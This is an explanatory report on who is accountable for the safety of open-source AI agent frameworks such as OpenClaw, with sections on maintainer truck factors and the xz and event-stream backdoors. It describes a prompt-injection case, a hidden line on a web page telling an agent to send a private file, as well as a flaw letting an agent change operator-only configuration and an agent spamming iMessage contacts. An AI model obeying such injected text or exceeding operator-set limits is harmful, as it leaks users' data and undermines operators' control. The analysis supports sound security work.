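# Who is accountable for the safety of widely used open-source agent frameworks

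## What an agent framework is and who has a hand in its safety

An agent framework is software that connects a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to tools, files and accounts, so that the model can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A user can send a chat message asking it to clear an inbox, book a table or edit a file, and the framework carries out the steps on the user's computer and through their accounts. Several widely used frameworks are open source, which means anyone may read the code, change it and build a product on it, usually free of charge.

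The people who write open-source agent frameworks often have no contract with the people who run them. A few maintainers (people with the right to accept changes to a project or publish its releases) can put new code onto a very large number of machines. Companies also sell products built on the same code. If an agent leaks its user's mail, the cause may lie in the framework, the model, an add-on or the settings, and a different party controls each.

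OpenClaw is the best-documented example. Peter Steinberger, a programmer working from Austria, started it as a weekend project, and the developer Simon Willison (2026) dates its first code to 25 November 2025. Steinberger gave up the original name, Clawd, when lawyers for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected. He tried Moltbot, then settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026 (Padmanabhan, 2026, *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time*). By then, according to OpenClaw's renaming announcement, the project had drawn two million visitors in a week and had over 100,000 stars (users' public bookmarks) on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, counted more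 than 360,000 stars in May, the sixth-highest total on GitHub. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 for 26 August. By then public interest had cooled considerably from its March peak (Franzen, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*), and the developers aimed version 2.0, at the end of August, at teams and companies. Stars measure attention better than use. OpenClaw's July figure for use is 4.5 million new "claws" a week, but OpenClaw does not define a claw.

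### One request, from message to action

Pirch and colleagues trace the request "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet" through an agent of this type. Suppose the user sends it over WhatsApp and the spreadsheet is in an online account.

The message goes to the gateway, a program that runs constantly on the user's machine or a rented server. United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* describes it as a background process that keeps reading files, browsing and sending mail while its owner sleeps. The gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent, for instance by consulting a list of approved accounts. It then matches the message to a stored conversation, called a session, and puts the message in a queue. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* explains that the queue prevents two runs from working on the same session at once.

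Next, the runtime, the part of the framework that coordinates the work, assembles text and sends it to a language model. The text includes standing instructions, the chat history, remembered facts such as the user's home city, and descriptions of the available tools and any installed skills. Skills are add-ons, made of instructions and often code, that give the agent new abilities. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that lets the user switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others.

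The model returns text and can do nothing else. It cannot open a web page or touch a file. What it can produce is a tool call: the name of a tool and the arguments for it, in a format that the runtime can parse. The runtime runs the tool and hands back the result. Pirch and colleagues write the procedure as a loop over a list of messages M, which starts out holding the assembled instructions and the user's request:

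1. Compute x = LLM(M), the model's next output, and append x to M.
2. If x is a tool call, run the tool and append its result to M.
3. Stop if the model signals that the task is complete, or if the number of passes has reached a maximum. Otherwise go back to step 1.

For the forecast, one pass might fetch the weather, the next write the spreadsheet, and the last compose the reply, which the gateway delivers over WhatsApp. Longer jobs take many more passes. OpenClaw limits a single run to 48 hours by default.

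OpenClaw is a runtime that executes tool calls produced by a separate model. One company trains the model, and other people wrote the runtime. This division matters for accountability, and the nickname "Claude with hands" obscures it. freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* rejects the nickname as almost entirely wrong.

To write to the spreadsheet, the agent acts with the user's own authority, using account credentials and API keys, which are secret codes that a program presents in place of a password. The spreadsheet service treats any request with a valid key as the owner's. The same goes for mail, calendars and the computer itself. When Willison asked his own OpenClaw session in February 2026 to list its tools, the list covered reading, writing and editing files, searching the web, controlling a browser and running shell commands. A shell command can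 do most of what a user could do at the keyboard. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that on a standard single-user installation such commands run without a request for approval, and describes this as "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience.

### Why a flaw costs more here than in a library

A library is code that other programs use for one job, such as drawing charts or reading dates. A flaw in a library can be serious because the library runs with all the rights of the program that uses it. But a charting library doesn't need to read anyone's mail, take instructions from strangers or send anything out. An agent framework is designed to do all three in one program. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) cites security experts who worried about this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication,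 which one researcher called the "lethal trifecta".

The forecast request shows how the three combine. Suppose the weather page contains a line, invisible to a human visitor, telling any AI system to send the contents of a private file to a certain address. The runtime fetches the page and appends its text to M, alongside the user's request. The model receives one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably separates the owner's wishes from a stranger's. If the model then outputs a tool call that sends the file, the runtime executes it with the owner's credentials. This attack is called prompt injection. The theft fails if any one of the private file, the stranger's text or the outgoing channel is missing, although a manipulated agent that cannot send anything could still delete things.

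Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of this kind, including OpenClaw, and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in the same context. All four also enforce file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who subverts one is well placed to subvert the other. Operating systems faced similar problems decades ago. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and the runtime to the kernel, the core of the system that decides what a user may touch. Written warnings to the model do not count as enforcement, because later text can override them. They conclude that well-known operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the flaws, though some abilities of these agents remain insecure by design. If they are right, ordinary engineering could address much of the danger, and it makes sense to ask who should do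 it.

Familiar kinds of bug also do more damage in an agent framework. Wang and colleagues cite a report by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent on a visitor's machine without a browser plug-in or any further action by the user. Whoever takes over the agent can use its keys. Harm can also happen without an attacker. One user reported giving the agent access to iMessage, after which it sent hundreds of unwanted messages.

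### How a fix gets from a report to a user's machine

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Anyone can propose a change to OpenClaw by submitting a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and then accepts or rejects. An accepted change reaches most users only after someone publishes it to a package registry, a service such as npm or PyPI from which computers download and update programs by name. OpenClaw's installation notes describe three channels on npm: "latest", "beta" and "dev". Whoever can publish to "latest" decides what ordinary users receive at their next update, and that may not be the person who reviewed the code.

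Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a security flaw reports it privately and publishes it once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. OpenClaw's developers ask finders to write to a security address and to post nothing until the fix is out. The maintainers then publish an advisory, a notice drafted in private that describes the vulnerability and the versions it affects. An authorised body may also assign the flaw a CVE, a public identifier that people can use to refer to the same flaw when they discuss it or scan for it.

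An OpenClaw advisory from spring 2026, reproduced in the vulnerability database OSV (2026), describes a flaw that let the agent change parts of the gateway's configuration that only the operator should control. The operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs an agent. The maintainers rated the flaw "high" because the model is not a trusted party in their security design. OpenClaw had relied on a list of forbidden changes. Version 2026.4.23 instead permits only a short list of changes, but operators must install it to be protected.

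Pirch and colleagues count over 100 CVEs for OpenClaw since its release, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. That is a lot for a project about half a year old, but the count alone is a poor measure of quality, since more people look for flaws in a famous project than in a neglected one, which can have a clean record because nobody checked.

Anyone who dislikes how the maintainers run a project can make a fork, a copy that is then developed separately. The developers of a fork have to do their own safety work, because a fix to the original doesn't protect the copy until someone applies it there. GitHub lists 81,000 forks of OpenClaw, but that figure includes the working copies that contributors make to prepare pull requests, so it isn't a count of rival projects.

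### Who could answer, and for what

Seven kinds of party have some control over whether an agent such as OpenClaw is safe to run.

| Party | In OpenClaw's case | What the party controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainer | Steinberger, paid staff, volunteers | Which changes go in, the default settings, the timing of releases |
| Foundation | OpenClaw Foundation, announced in July 2026 | Staff, funding, rules for running the project |
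| Sponsor | OpenAI, the University of Michigan and others | Money, engineers' time, the conditions on both |
| Model provider | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | How well the model resists hostile text |
| Package registry | npm | Who may publish under a name, removal of bad releases |
| Downstream vendor (a company that builds a product or service on someone else's open-source project) | NVIDIA with NemoClaw, Microsoft with Scout | The version it ships, added safeguards, terms for customers |
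| Operator | Anyone who installs it | Who may message the agent, which accounts it can use, when to update |

Some companies belong in more than one row. OpenAI provides models, donates to the foundation and employs Steinberger, who leads a team that works on shared improvements to the product. According to the foundation's July announcement, Steinberger also continues to make the decisions about OpenClaw, "especially the technical ones". Microsoft sells a product based on OpenClaw, contributes code to it, and owns GitHub, which owns npm. A company with three roles could prevent a failure in any of them, but it can also point to whichever role carries the least blame.

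The people who control OpenClaw also have too little time for it. In January 2026 Steinberger wrote that the project had grown "far beyond what I could maintain alone". A later OpenClaw post on security describes an "army of maintainers" who sort reports, review patches and ship releases, and says that most of them have day jobs.

Operators have more control over settings than anyone else involved, but they often know the least about what the settings do. OpenClaw's developers explain in their documentation that everyone who can message a tool-using agent shares the authority its owner gave it, so adding the agent to a group chat gives the whole group some of that authority. They also say that they close reports of prompt injection without action unless the injection gets past some other safeguard. This policy has some justification, since no maintainer can repair a language model, and the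 developers advise operators to assume that the model "can be manipulated" and to limit the damage in advance. But the maintainers also chose the default that lets commands run without approval, and Pirch and colleagues found that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Few people who install a chat assistant have that knowledge. When Steinberger joined OpenAI, he said he wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and he acknowledged that this would need much more thought about safety.

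Some vendors offer to make these frameworks safer. In February 2026 Kris Marszalek, who had paid $70 million for the domain ai.com, advertised a version of OpenClaw with tighter security for people without technical skills. Willison thought at the time that it looked like vaporware, because visitors could only reserve a name.

### Three meanings of "accountable"

Being accountable for an agent's safety can mean having to do the safety work, explain what happened, or compensate people who were injured. The safety work includes handling vulnerability reports and releasing software carefully.

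In the case of the leaked file, different parties may have to fix the problem, explain it and bear the loss. A maintainer could make the framework ask before it sends a file, or the model provider could train the model to better resist text like the hidden line. In either case, the operator would have to replace any exposed keys. The record of which page carried the hidden line is on the operator's machine, but only the maintainers can explain why the default settings allowed the file to be sent. The victim bears the loss unless they can recover it from someone else, which is difficult when the code is published under the MIT licence, a short permission to use it that disclaims liability.

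Accountability also requires someone who can insist that the work be done or explained. An employer can insist that a paid maintainer read security reports, and a customer with a contract can demand an explanation from a vendor. Nobody can require a volunteer to fix a flaw, even if that volunteer has fixed others before.

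## How many people maintain popular open-source projects

If nobody can require a volunteer to fix a flaw, users need someone who is willing to fix it and knows the code well enough. Many popular projects have only one or two such people. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of OpenSSL, a cryptography library that two thirds of all web servers used. One developer maintained it until 2014, the year of the Heartbleed bug, which affected millions of sites. Lasse Collin was the sole maintainer of the compression software xz. Steinberger has admitted that OpenClaw was too founder-driven.

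People have worried about software projects depending on too few developers since at least 1994. That year, an American government employee attended a meeting where the main objection to the programming language Python was its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum, as Avelino, Passos and colleagues recount in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). A project's truck factor measures this dependence as the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of the code without anyone who knows it.

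### Computing a truck factor

Avelino and colleagues' 2016 method works from a project's Git history, the record of who changed which file and when. It discards documentation and third-party code, merges accounts that seem to belong to the same person, and then scores each developer's "degree of authorship" for each file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

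Suppose Ana created a file and changed it five times, and Bo changed it three times. Ana scores 4.77 and Bo 3.21, so Ana is the only author. After two more changes, Bo would have changed the file as often as Ana, but Ana would still score higher, 4.64 to 3.54, because the formula favors the file's creator. Bo's score would then be 76% of Ana's, which is enough to make Bo a co-author.

Once every file has its authors, the truck factor comes from a short loop:

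1. Start at zero and count the files that have at least one author.
2. If fewer than half of them do, stop.
3. Otherwise remove the developer with the most files, add one to the truck factor, and count again.

In an invented project of ten files, Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Bo of 5 to 8, Chen of 8 and 9, and Dee of 10. Removing Ana leaves files 1 to 4 without an author, but the other six still have one, so the loop continues. Bo now has the most files and is removed next. Only files 8, 9 and 10 still have an author, which is fewer than half, so the loop stops at a truck factor of 2. If Bo had never worked on files 5 and 6, removing Ana would have left six files without an author, and the truck factor would be 1.

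In 2016 Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor, the number of developers a project can lose before it is in trouble, for 133 popular GitHub projects. It was 1 for 34% of the projects and 2 for another 31%. Linux had the highest, at 57. They then asked the projects' developers about the results and got usable replies from 62 projects. Developers of 49 agreed at least partly about who the main authors were. On whether losing those people would put the project in trouble, developers of 30 agreed at least partly and developers of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought somebody else would take over. Two of the projects had already lost their main author and carried on. In a third, the GitHub client PocketHub, a GitHub employee had authored 78% of the files, and work almost ceased after GitHub stopped maintaining it.

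A project's truck factor depends on which files researchers count and how they measure authorship. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers submit, and 2 when it excluded them. The web framework Rails scored 9 in 2016 and 455 in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025), which used a formula based on lines added. Rails has changed since 2016, but the formula probably accounts for most of the fifty-fold difference. Truck factors can therefore be compared within a study, but hardly at all between studies.

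The truck factor also leaves out publishing rights, which Git history doesn't record. A project can have ten people who know its code but only one who has the password to its npm account. Maintainer concentration covers both knowledge of the code and the right to publish it.

Counts that don't use an authorship formula also show a few people writing most of the code. The Linux Foundation and Harvard's second census of open-source software, from 2022, found that in one dataset 136 developers had written over 80% of the lines added to the 50 leading packages.

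### What happens when the core developers leave

In a 2019 follow-up, Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular projects, 57% of which had a truck factor of 1. They called a project abandoned when all its truck-factor developers had stopped committing code at least a year before the project's latest change. By that definition, 315 projects (16%) had been abandoned. Of these, 128 recovered, and a single new developer was enough in 86% of the recoveries. Recovery began within a year in 64% of them.

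Thirty-three of the people who had stepped in replied to a survey. Just over half said they did it because they were using the software, which suggests that a widely used project has a better chance of rescue. The barrier they mentioned most was lack of time. The second was lack of access to the main repository, mentioned by five people, and in some of those cases the maintainers who could have granted it were no longer around. Without that access, a rescuer can only fork the project, and the fork's fixes do not reach people who installed the original.

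In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on 36,464 projects and found that about 89% had lost all their core developers at least once. Only 27% of those attracted a new one. Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the 2024 sample, which included projects with as few as 20 stars and 10 contributors. Part also seems to come from how each study defined leaving. The 2019 study counted a developer as having left only if other people kept working on the project for another year, so a project where everybody stopped on the same day was never "abandoned". Nourry and colleagues counted any core developer who had been inactive for a year, so their 89% includes programs that were finished or obsolete, and that perhaps nobody missed. The 2019 study's 16% is the better guide for software that millions of people run, although it predates agent frameworks.

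The projects that recovered were younger and had fewer developers than the others in the 2019 study, but were older and had more contributors in the 2024 study. Both studies found that departures cluster early in a project's life. In the 2019 study, 59% happened in the first two years. OpenClaw is just over a year old, so it is still in that early period.

### Who is paid to do the work

More than 400 maintainers answered a survey in mid-2024 by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports that 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, the same share as a year before. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* divides that group into the 44% who would appreciate being paid and the 16% who would not want it. Maintenance was an explicit part of a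 salaried job for 24%. Payment usually comes with obligations, but it would be hard to use it to make the 16% accountable because they don't want it.

Pay is associated with more security work. The DevOps.com article *survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that 70% of paid maintainers and 54% of unpaid ones provided fixes and recommendations for vulnerabilities. The figures were 75% and 59% for static analysis (scanning code for errors without running it), and 76% and 68% for two-factor authentication. The article also repeats Tidelift's claim that paid maintainers are 55% more likely to follow critical practices, but none of these three gaps is nearly that large, so the claim must be based on other practices in the survey. Tidelift also has an interest in the result. And companies may prefer to fund projects that are already well run, in which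 case the pay didn't cause the better practices.

Sonar's *maintainer burnout is real* reports from the same survey that 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. According to ITPro's *The open source industry is booming as firms invest billions*, maintainers receive 4% of companies' direct funding for open source, while contractors receive more than half. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes a widening gap between the number of participants in projects and the number of maintainers "with a sense of ownership", and mentions that newcomers bring repetitive questions and duplicate reports.

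### Stars and contributors in agent frameworks

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) covers the public GitHub history of 15 agent frameworks from late 2022 to March 2026. The researchers, three at the network company Cisco and one at Indiana University, collected data on 808,042 stars, 73,997 pull requests and 86,241 commits, which are recorded changes to the code. After filtering out bots by their account names, they counted about 12,600 people who had submitted code. The sample does not include OpenClaw.

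The paper's main measure is contributor density, the number of code contributors per 1,000 stars. AutoGPT, an early program that let a model pursue a goal in a loop, gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, after demonstrations spread on social media. By March 2026 it had 182,405 stars and 1,716 contributors, a density of 9.4. (The abstract gives the figure as "fewer than 9", which the paper's data do not support.) LangChain, a toolkit that several other frameworks build on, had fewer stars and three times as many contributors, for a density of 41.2.

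The researchers flagged a star as suspicious if it showed at least two of three signals: an account no more than a week old, an empty profile, or a burst of 50 or more stars in an hour. They flagged 16.8% of AutoGPT's stars and 27.7% of the stars for Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. They do not claim that anyone bought these stars, and a surge of real interest can produce the same bursts. The flagged stars don't explain the low density, because AutoGPT's density would rise to only about 11 without them.

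To measure retention, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the people who first contributed within 180 days of a framework's creation later contributed again.

| Framework | Contributors per 1,000 stars | Early contributors | Share who returned | Share with signs of working for the parent organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 25.9 | 80 | 69% | 58% |
| Microsoft Semantic Kernel | 22.5 | 210 | 68% | 42% |
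| Pydantic AI | 42.3 | 33 | 64% | 15% |
| LangChain | 41.2 | 569 | about 45% | 1% |
| AutoGPT | 9.4 | 431 | under 35% | 1% |

The two Microsoft projects had the highest contributor retention rates, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to people returning because it was their job. LangChain kept nearly half of a much larger group that included hardly any employees. The researchers attribute this to developers who had built their own products on LangChain and needed it to work. Across the sample, most people who had not returned within 90 days never did.

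These figures don't measure how concentrated the work is. A framework where 600 people each wrote a similar amount would have the same density as one where a single person wrote nearly everything and the other 599 corrected typing errors. In Sprockets, an older library for web applications, Avelino and colleagues found 61 developers, but two of them had made 95% of the commits and 27 had changed a single line each. At least one estimate exists for AutoGPT, by Cury and Avelino, who computed a truck factor of 6. Six people is a small core for a project with well over a thousand contributors, though it is larger than most popular projects had in 2019.

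The sample can't show how often agent frameworks are abandoned, either, because Zhang and colleagues chose projects that were still visible and active in early 2026. Older abandonment rates may not apply to agent frameworks. In *Open Source Is Not One Thing*, Ouf and Hussein (2026) sort open-source projects into fourteen types by who drives them and why, and warn that a finding about one type need not hold for another. Microsoft publishes three of the fifteen frameworks, and Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face publish one each. Some developers in the 2019 survey thought the truck factor was irrelevant to a project with a company behind it, since the company can hire a replacement. This holds only as long as the company wants the project, and in PocketHub's case the company stopped wanting it.

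### Code that nobody wrote by hand

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that the person who committed a file knows what is in it. Git records who committed a change, but usually not how they produced it. If Ana has a coding agent write a new file and commits it under her own name, she counts as its author under the 2016 formula, even if she has never read it.

Cury and Avelino tried to estimate how much this matters. They searched GitHub for source files containing links to shared ChatGPT conversations, compared the code in the conversations with the lines the developers had added, and found an average copying rate of 39%. They then simulated the same copying in 24 of the most-starred projects on GitHub. For each developer, they randomly picked between 10% and 50% of the files and withdrew credit for 39% of the lines the developer had added to them. They ran five scenarios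 per project, 120 in all. The truck factor changed in 87 scenarios and fell in 86 of those, by a median of two developers. Under their formula, Linux's truck factor fell from 604 to 564 in the heaviest scenario, while AutoGPT's stayed at 6 in all five.

The result was almost bound to go in this direction, because withdrawing credit for lines lowers the scores used to compute the truck factor. Cury and Avelino assume that people learn less from code they paste than from code they write. They cite studies of students to support this, but they did not test what any maintainer knew. The simulation does show that the metric is fragile even under mild conditions. Its heaviest scenario removes credit for roughly a fifth of the lines, far less than would be removed in a project where agents write most of the code.

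A maintainer can know such code if they read it properly before accepting it. Writing a file doesn't guarantee that its author will keep knowing it. In 2015, a developer of the programming language Clojure told Avelino and colleagues that even the original author has to approach old code "with essentially fresh eyes". A maintainer today can also ask a model to explain an unfamiliar file, which makes taking over a stranger's project easier than it was in 2015.

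The reasons behind the code are harder to recover. Another respondent, from the game library libGDX, said that the real loss to a project is institutional memory, which no automatic count can capture unless all the project's communication is public. When an agent writes the code, the instructions that explain a design may exist only in one person's private session. Someone fixing a vulnerability needs to know why a check is there and what will break without it, and a model given only the finished code can produce only a guess. In the extreme case, where fewer than half the files have an author to begin with, the 2016 algorithm stops at once and returns a truck factor of zero.

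Adding agents won't by itself make up for a shortage of maintainers. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) points out that a project still has to decide which problems matter and which changes to accept, and that the capacity to make these decisions becomes scarce once code is easy to produce.

### The case for a small group

When a project has one maintainer, it is clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. Anyone who finds a flaw knows whom to contact, and the maintainer can publish a fix the same afternoon without anyone else's approval. In a project with forty maintainers, a report can sit unread because each assumes that another is handling it.

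Some evidence favours smaller teams. In the 2019 study, projects that recovered had a median of 32 developers, against 47 for those that did not, although the effect was small. Nourry and colleagues cite research on 174 projects that linked high turnover among core developers to slower bug fixing, and found high turnover in larger projects and those owned by organisations. One maintainer who stays may be more useful than several who keep leaving. But neither abandonment study measured how quickly projects fix security flaws, so the claim that a lone maintainer fixes them faster is plausible but unproven.

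Verlaan and Pouwelse accept that concentrated responsibility can be efficient while a project is healthy, but call it brittle once the core group becomes unstable. If a lone maintainer falls ill, no one is left to answer reports. A lone maintainer may be able to publish a fix in an afternoon, but without a second reader, a mistake can be released just as quickly.

Most of the advantage comes from having one person in charge of decisions, and a project can keep that while a second person learns the code and has permission to publish it. Five of the 33 rescuers in the 2019 survey would have had an easier time if someone had arranged this in advance. But a second publisher gives attackers a second account to steal, and an overworked maintainer may not know much about the stranger who offers to help.

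## The xz backdoor and how a stranger became a maintainer

Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression tool commonly used to package Linux software, as an unpaid hobby. He accepted help from a stranger using the name Jia Tan, who became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 published a version of xz containing a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor let whoever controlled it run any command through SSH, the usual program for remote logins, without logging in. Nobody has established who Tan was, or whether the name stood for one person or several.

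### Two years of useful work

*Timeline of the xz open source attack*, by the programmer Russ Cox (2024), reconstructs Tan's approach from public records, mainly the project's mailing list and code history. Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a settings file for text editors. Collin first merged a change from Tan the following February. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's patches took too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May another account, named Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Tan might get a bigger role because his own resources were too limited.

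The complaints grew sharper in June, when Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and then suggested that he hand over one of the two versions. Collin had thought about this for a long time. He explained in a list message, which the forum user Thorned_Rose later quoted, that a co-maintainer would need skill, time and a lasting interest in this particular software. Tan seemed to have all three, and on 29 June Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

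Many of the email addresses behind that summer's complaints appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and were never used to post to the list again. Cox concludes that they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. The evidence is circumstantial, but it's hard to think of an innocent explanation for it.

Tan gained rights in stages. In October 2022 Collin added Tan to the project's organisation on GitHub, and in November he changed the address for bug reports so that they both received them. By the end of December Tan was merging changes directly. As The Intercept (2024) explains, a co-maintainer didn't need anyone's approval to add code. In March 2023 Tan became the contact for oss-fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to find flaws.

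Version 5.4.2 came out the same month. Tan signed its tag in the repository, but Collin built the files that people downloaded, according to Collin's review notes on the website of Tukaani, the project that xz belongs to. Cox counts this version as Tan's first release, although Tan only started building the files with versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3. From then on, Tan could write the code, publish it and read the reports of flaws in it.

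Most of Tan's work was legitimate. Collin later reviewed the commits from December 2022 onwards and marked the great majority as fine, sometimes with a remark about style or a small bug. He had asked for some of the largest ones himself. He identifies a change from January 2024 as the first that prepared for the backdoor. Cox suspects the groundwork began in June 2023, when a "Hans Jansen" contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later exploited. Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian, a large Linux distribution, to adopt the backdoored release. Even if Cox is right, Tan contributed to xz for about 20 months before it contained anything malicious for a reviewer to find.

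### The altered releases

On 23 February 2024 Tan added binary files to xz's collection of test inputs, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. Distributions, which assemble complete operating systems from thousands of separate projects, generally compiled xz from an archive that its maintainers prepared. This archive contained an altered build script that, during compilation, extracted hidden code from the test files and inserted it into liblzma, the library at the core of xz.

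Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes how the backdoor worked. The script acted only on 64-bit x86 Linux machines and only during builds of Debian or RPM packages, probably to hinder investigators. SSH itself doesn't use xz, but Debian and several other distributions had modified their SSH server to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises other programs. The systemd library the server used for this loaded liblzma. Once in the server's memory, the backdoor replaced a function that the server calls when it checks a login key.

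The first version of the backdoor had bugs. Early in March, Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, began reporting problems on Red Hat's systems at the point where the backdoor started. Tan published version 5.6.1 on 9 March with new test files and the plausible excuse that nobody could reproduce the old ones because they had been made with random data. In its release notes, XZ Utils (2025) now explains that the backdoor had bugs because "someone had forgot to run Valgrind".

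Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while tracing why SSH logins on a development version of Debian used so much processor time. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.299 seconds without it. He warned Debian and a private list of distributors on 28 March and published his findings the next day. By then the backdoored releases had mostly reached only pre-release versions of distributions.

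Freund didn't report the flaw to xz, because someone at xz appeared to be responsible for it. Coordinated disclosure works only if the recipient is honest. According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, the project's contact address forwarded mail to Tan until 30 March, so a private report would have gone to the attacker.

### Why reviewers missed it

Anyone who read the xz repository could see the test files but not the script that activated them, which was only in the release archive.

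The new test files looked ordinary because a compression program has to be tested on damaged and unusual files. Long before Tan arrived, xz's documentation included a warning that many of its test files were handmade and had no readable source. According to Collin's notes, the test program picks up every file in the folder, so even a suspicious reader would have found the new files in apparent use, although Freund thought that no test in 5.6.0 used them.

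The script's presence in the archive was normal too. Release archives of this kind contain many generated files that aren't in the repository, including other scripts with the same extension. Only this script's content was wrong, and to see that, someone had to generate the archive independently and compare it with the released one.

The archives Tan made for an earlier release, 5.4.5, recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. The simplest explanation was that Tan had used the standard packaging command instead of the project's own, but Tan wouldn't admit to it, even though that would have ended the questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead. The same comparison would probably have revealed the altered script in 5.6.0, although he might have mistaken the change for a harmless difference between versions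 of a tool.

### Who could have stopped it

The people working on libarchive, a library for archive files, had the first chance to notice something wrong. *XZ Utils Backdoor*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, recounts that in 2021 Tan's account contributed a change to libarchive that replaced a safe printing function with a less secure one, and that nobody objected at the time.

| When | Who | What they could have done |
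| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | libarchive's maintainers | Question the change |
| April to June 2022 | Readers of the xz mailing list | Ask who Kumar and Ens were |
| April to June 2022 | Companies and distributions that relied on xz | Offer Collin money or a developer they knew |
| March 2023 | Google | Check with Collin before sending oss-fuzz reports to Tan |
| Spring 2023 | Collin | Share the right to change code but keep building the releases |
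| February 2024 | Collin | Compare the 5.6.0 archive with one of his own |
| February and March 2024 | Packagers at Debian and Fedora | Build from the repository instead of Tan's archive |
| March 2024 | Developers who saw the Valgrind errors | Trace them without relying on Tan's explanation |

Some of these measures took little effort. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on 28 March 2024, the day Freund raised the alarm. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had never modified the SSH server, which kept liblzma out of it, and other distributions could have done the same. On 5 March, systemd's developers accepted a change that would have defeated the attack, though its author had proposed it as part of an effort to reduce dependencies. Cox mentions speculation that Tan saw this change coming and hurried.

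Collin appears in the table twice, and he had less time and money than anyone else in it. The companies that relied on xz had plenty of both, but no contract obliged them to help. Asking strangers to prove who they are is awkward in a volunteer project, where many honest people use pseudonyms. The project could have kept release builds separate without suspecting Tan, by deciding that the person who writes most of the code shouldn't also package it. But packaging was part of the work Collin needed help with.

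### The event-stream handover

The 2018 attack on event-stream is a reason to doubt Cox's claim that the xz backdoor was apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. Event-stream was a JavaScript library with nearly two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had stopped using it, and when a stranger called right9ctrl emailed to offer help, Tarr handed over the publishing rights. Within weeks the new maintainer made event-stream depend on another small package. Code added later to that package stole from users of a bitcoin wallet called Copay.

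The attacker put the malicious code in the npm package but left it out of the visible source, much as Tan did with the build script. Developers found it in November 2018 after somebody looked into an unexplained warning message, a clue about as small as the half-second delay Freund noticed.

Right9ctrl needed only an email and a few commits to take over event-stream, while Tan put in more than two years of work on xz. Tarr had stopped working on event-stream, whereas Collin stayed with xz, talked to Tan often and edited Tan's code. Much of that contact took place off the mailing list, and the commenter helsleym (2024) pointed out in *A backdoor in xz* that this made Tan's activities harder for others to audit. A previous maintainer who stays on offers more protection than one who leaves, but in Collin's case that protection covered only the code he looked at.

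### What changed at xz and in the foundations' advice

Collin did most of the repair work. GitHub suspended both his account and Tan's, and restored his on 2 April. Tan had emailed Richard Jones of Red Hat to get the new xz into Fedora. Jones (2024) considered any commit Tan had touched, going back two years or more, suspect until proven otherwise, and was inclined to fork the project. Collin instead reviewed the commits one by one. He published his finished review notes on 29 May 2024, together with a clean release, 5.6.2.

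That release also made the archive easier to check. Collin left out generated documentation and PDF manuals, removed two tests that depended on files nobody could easily reproduce, and explained how to recreate some of the other files. He also removed the feature Hans Jansen had introduced, though the project's stated reason was simplicity, not security.

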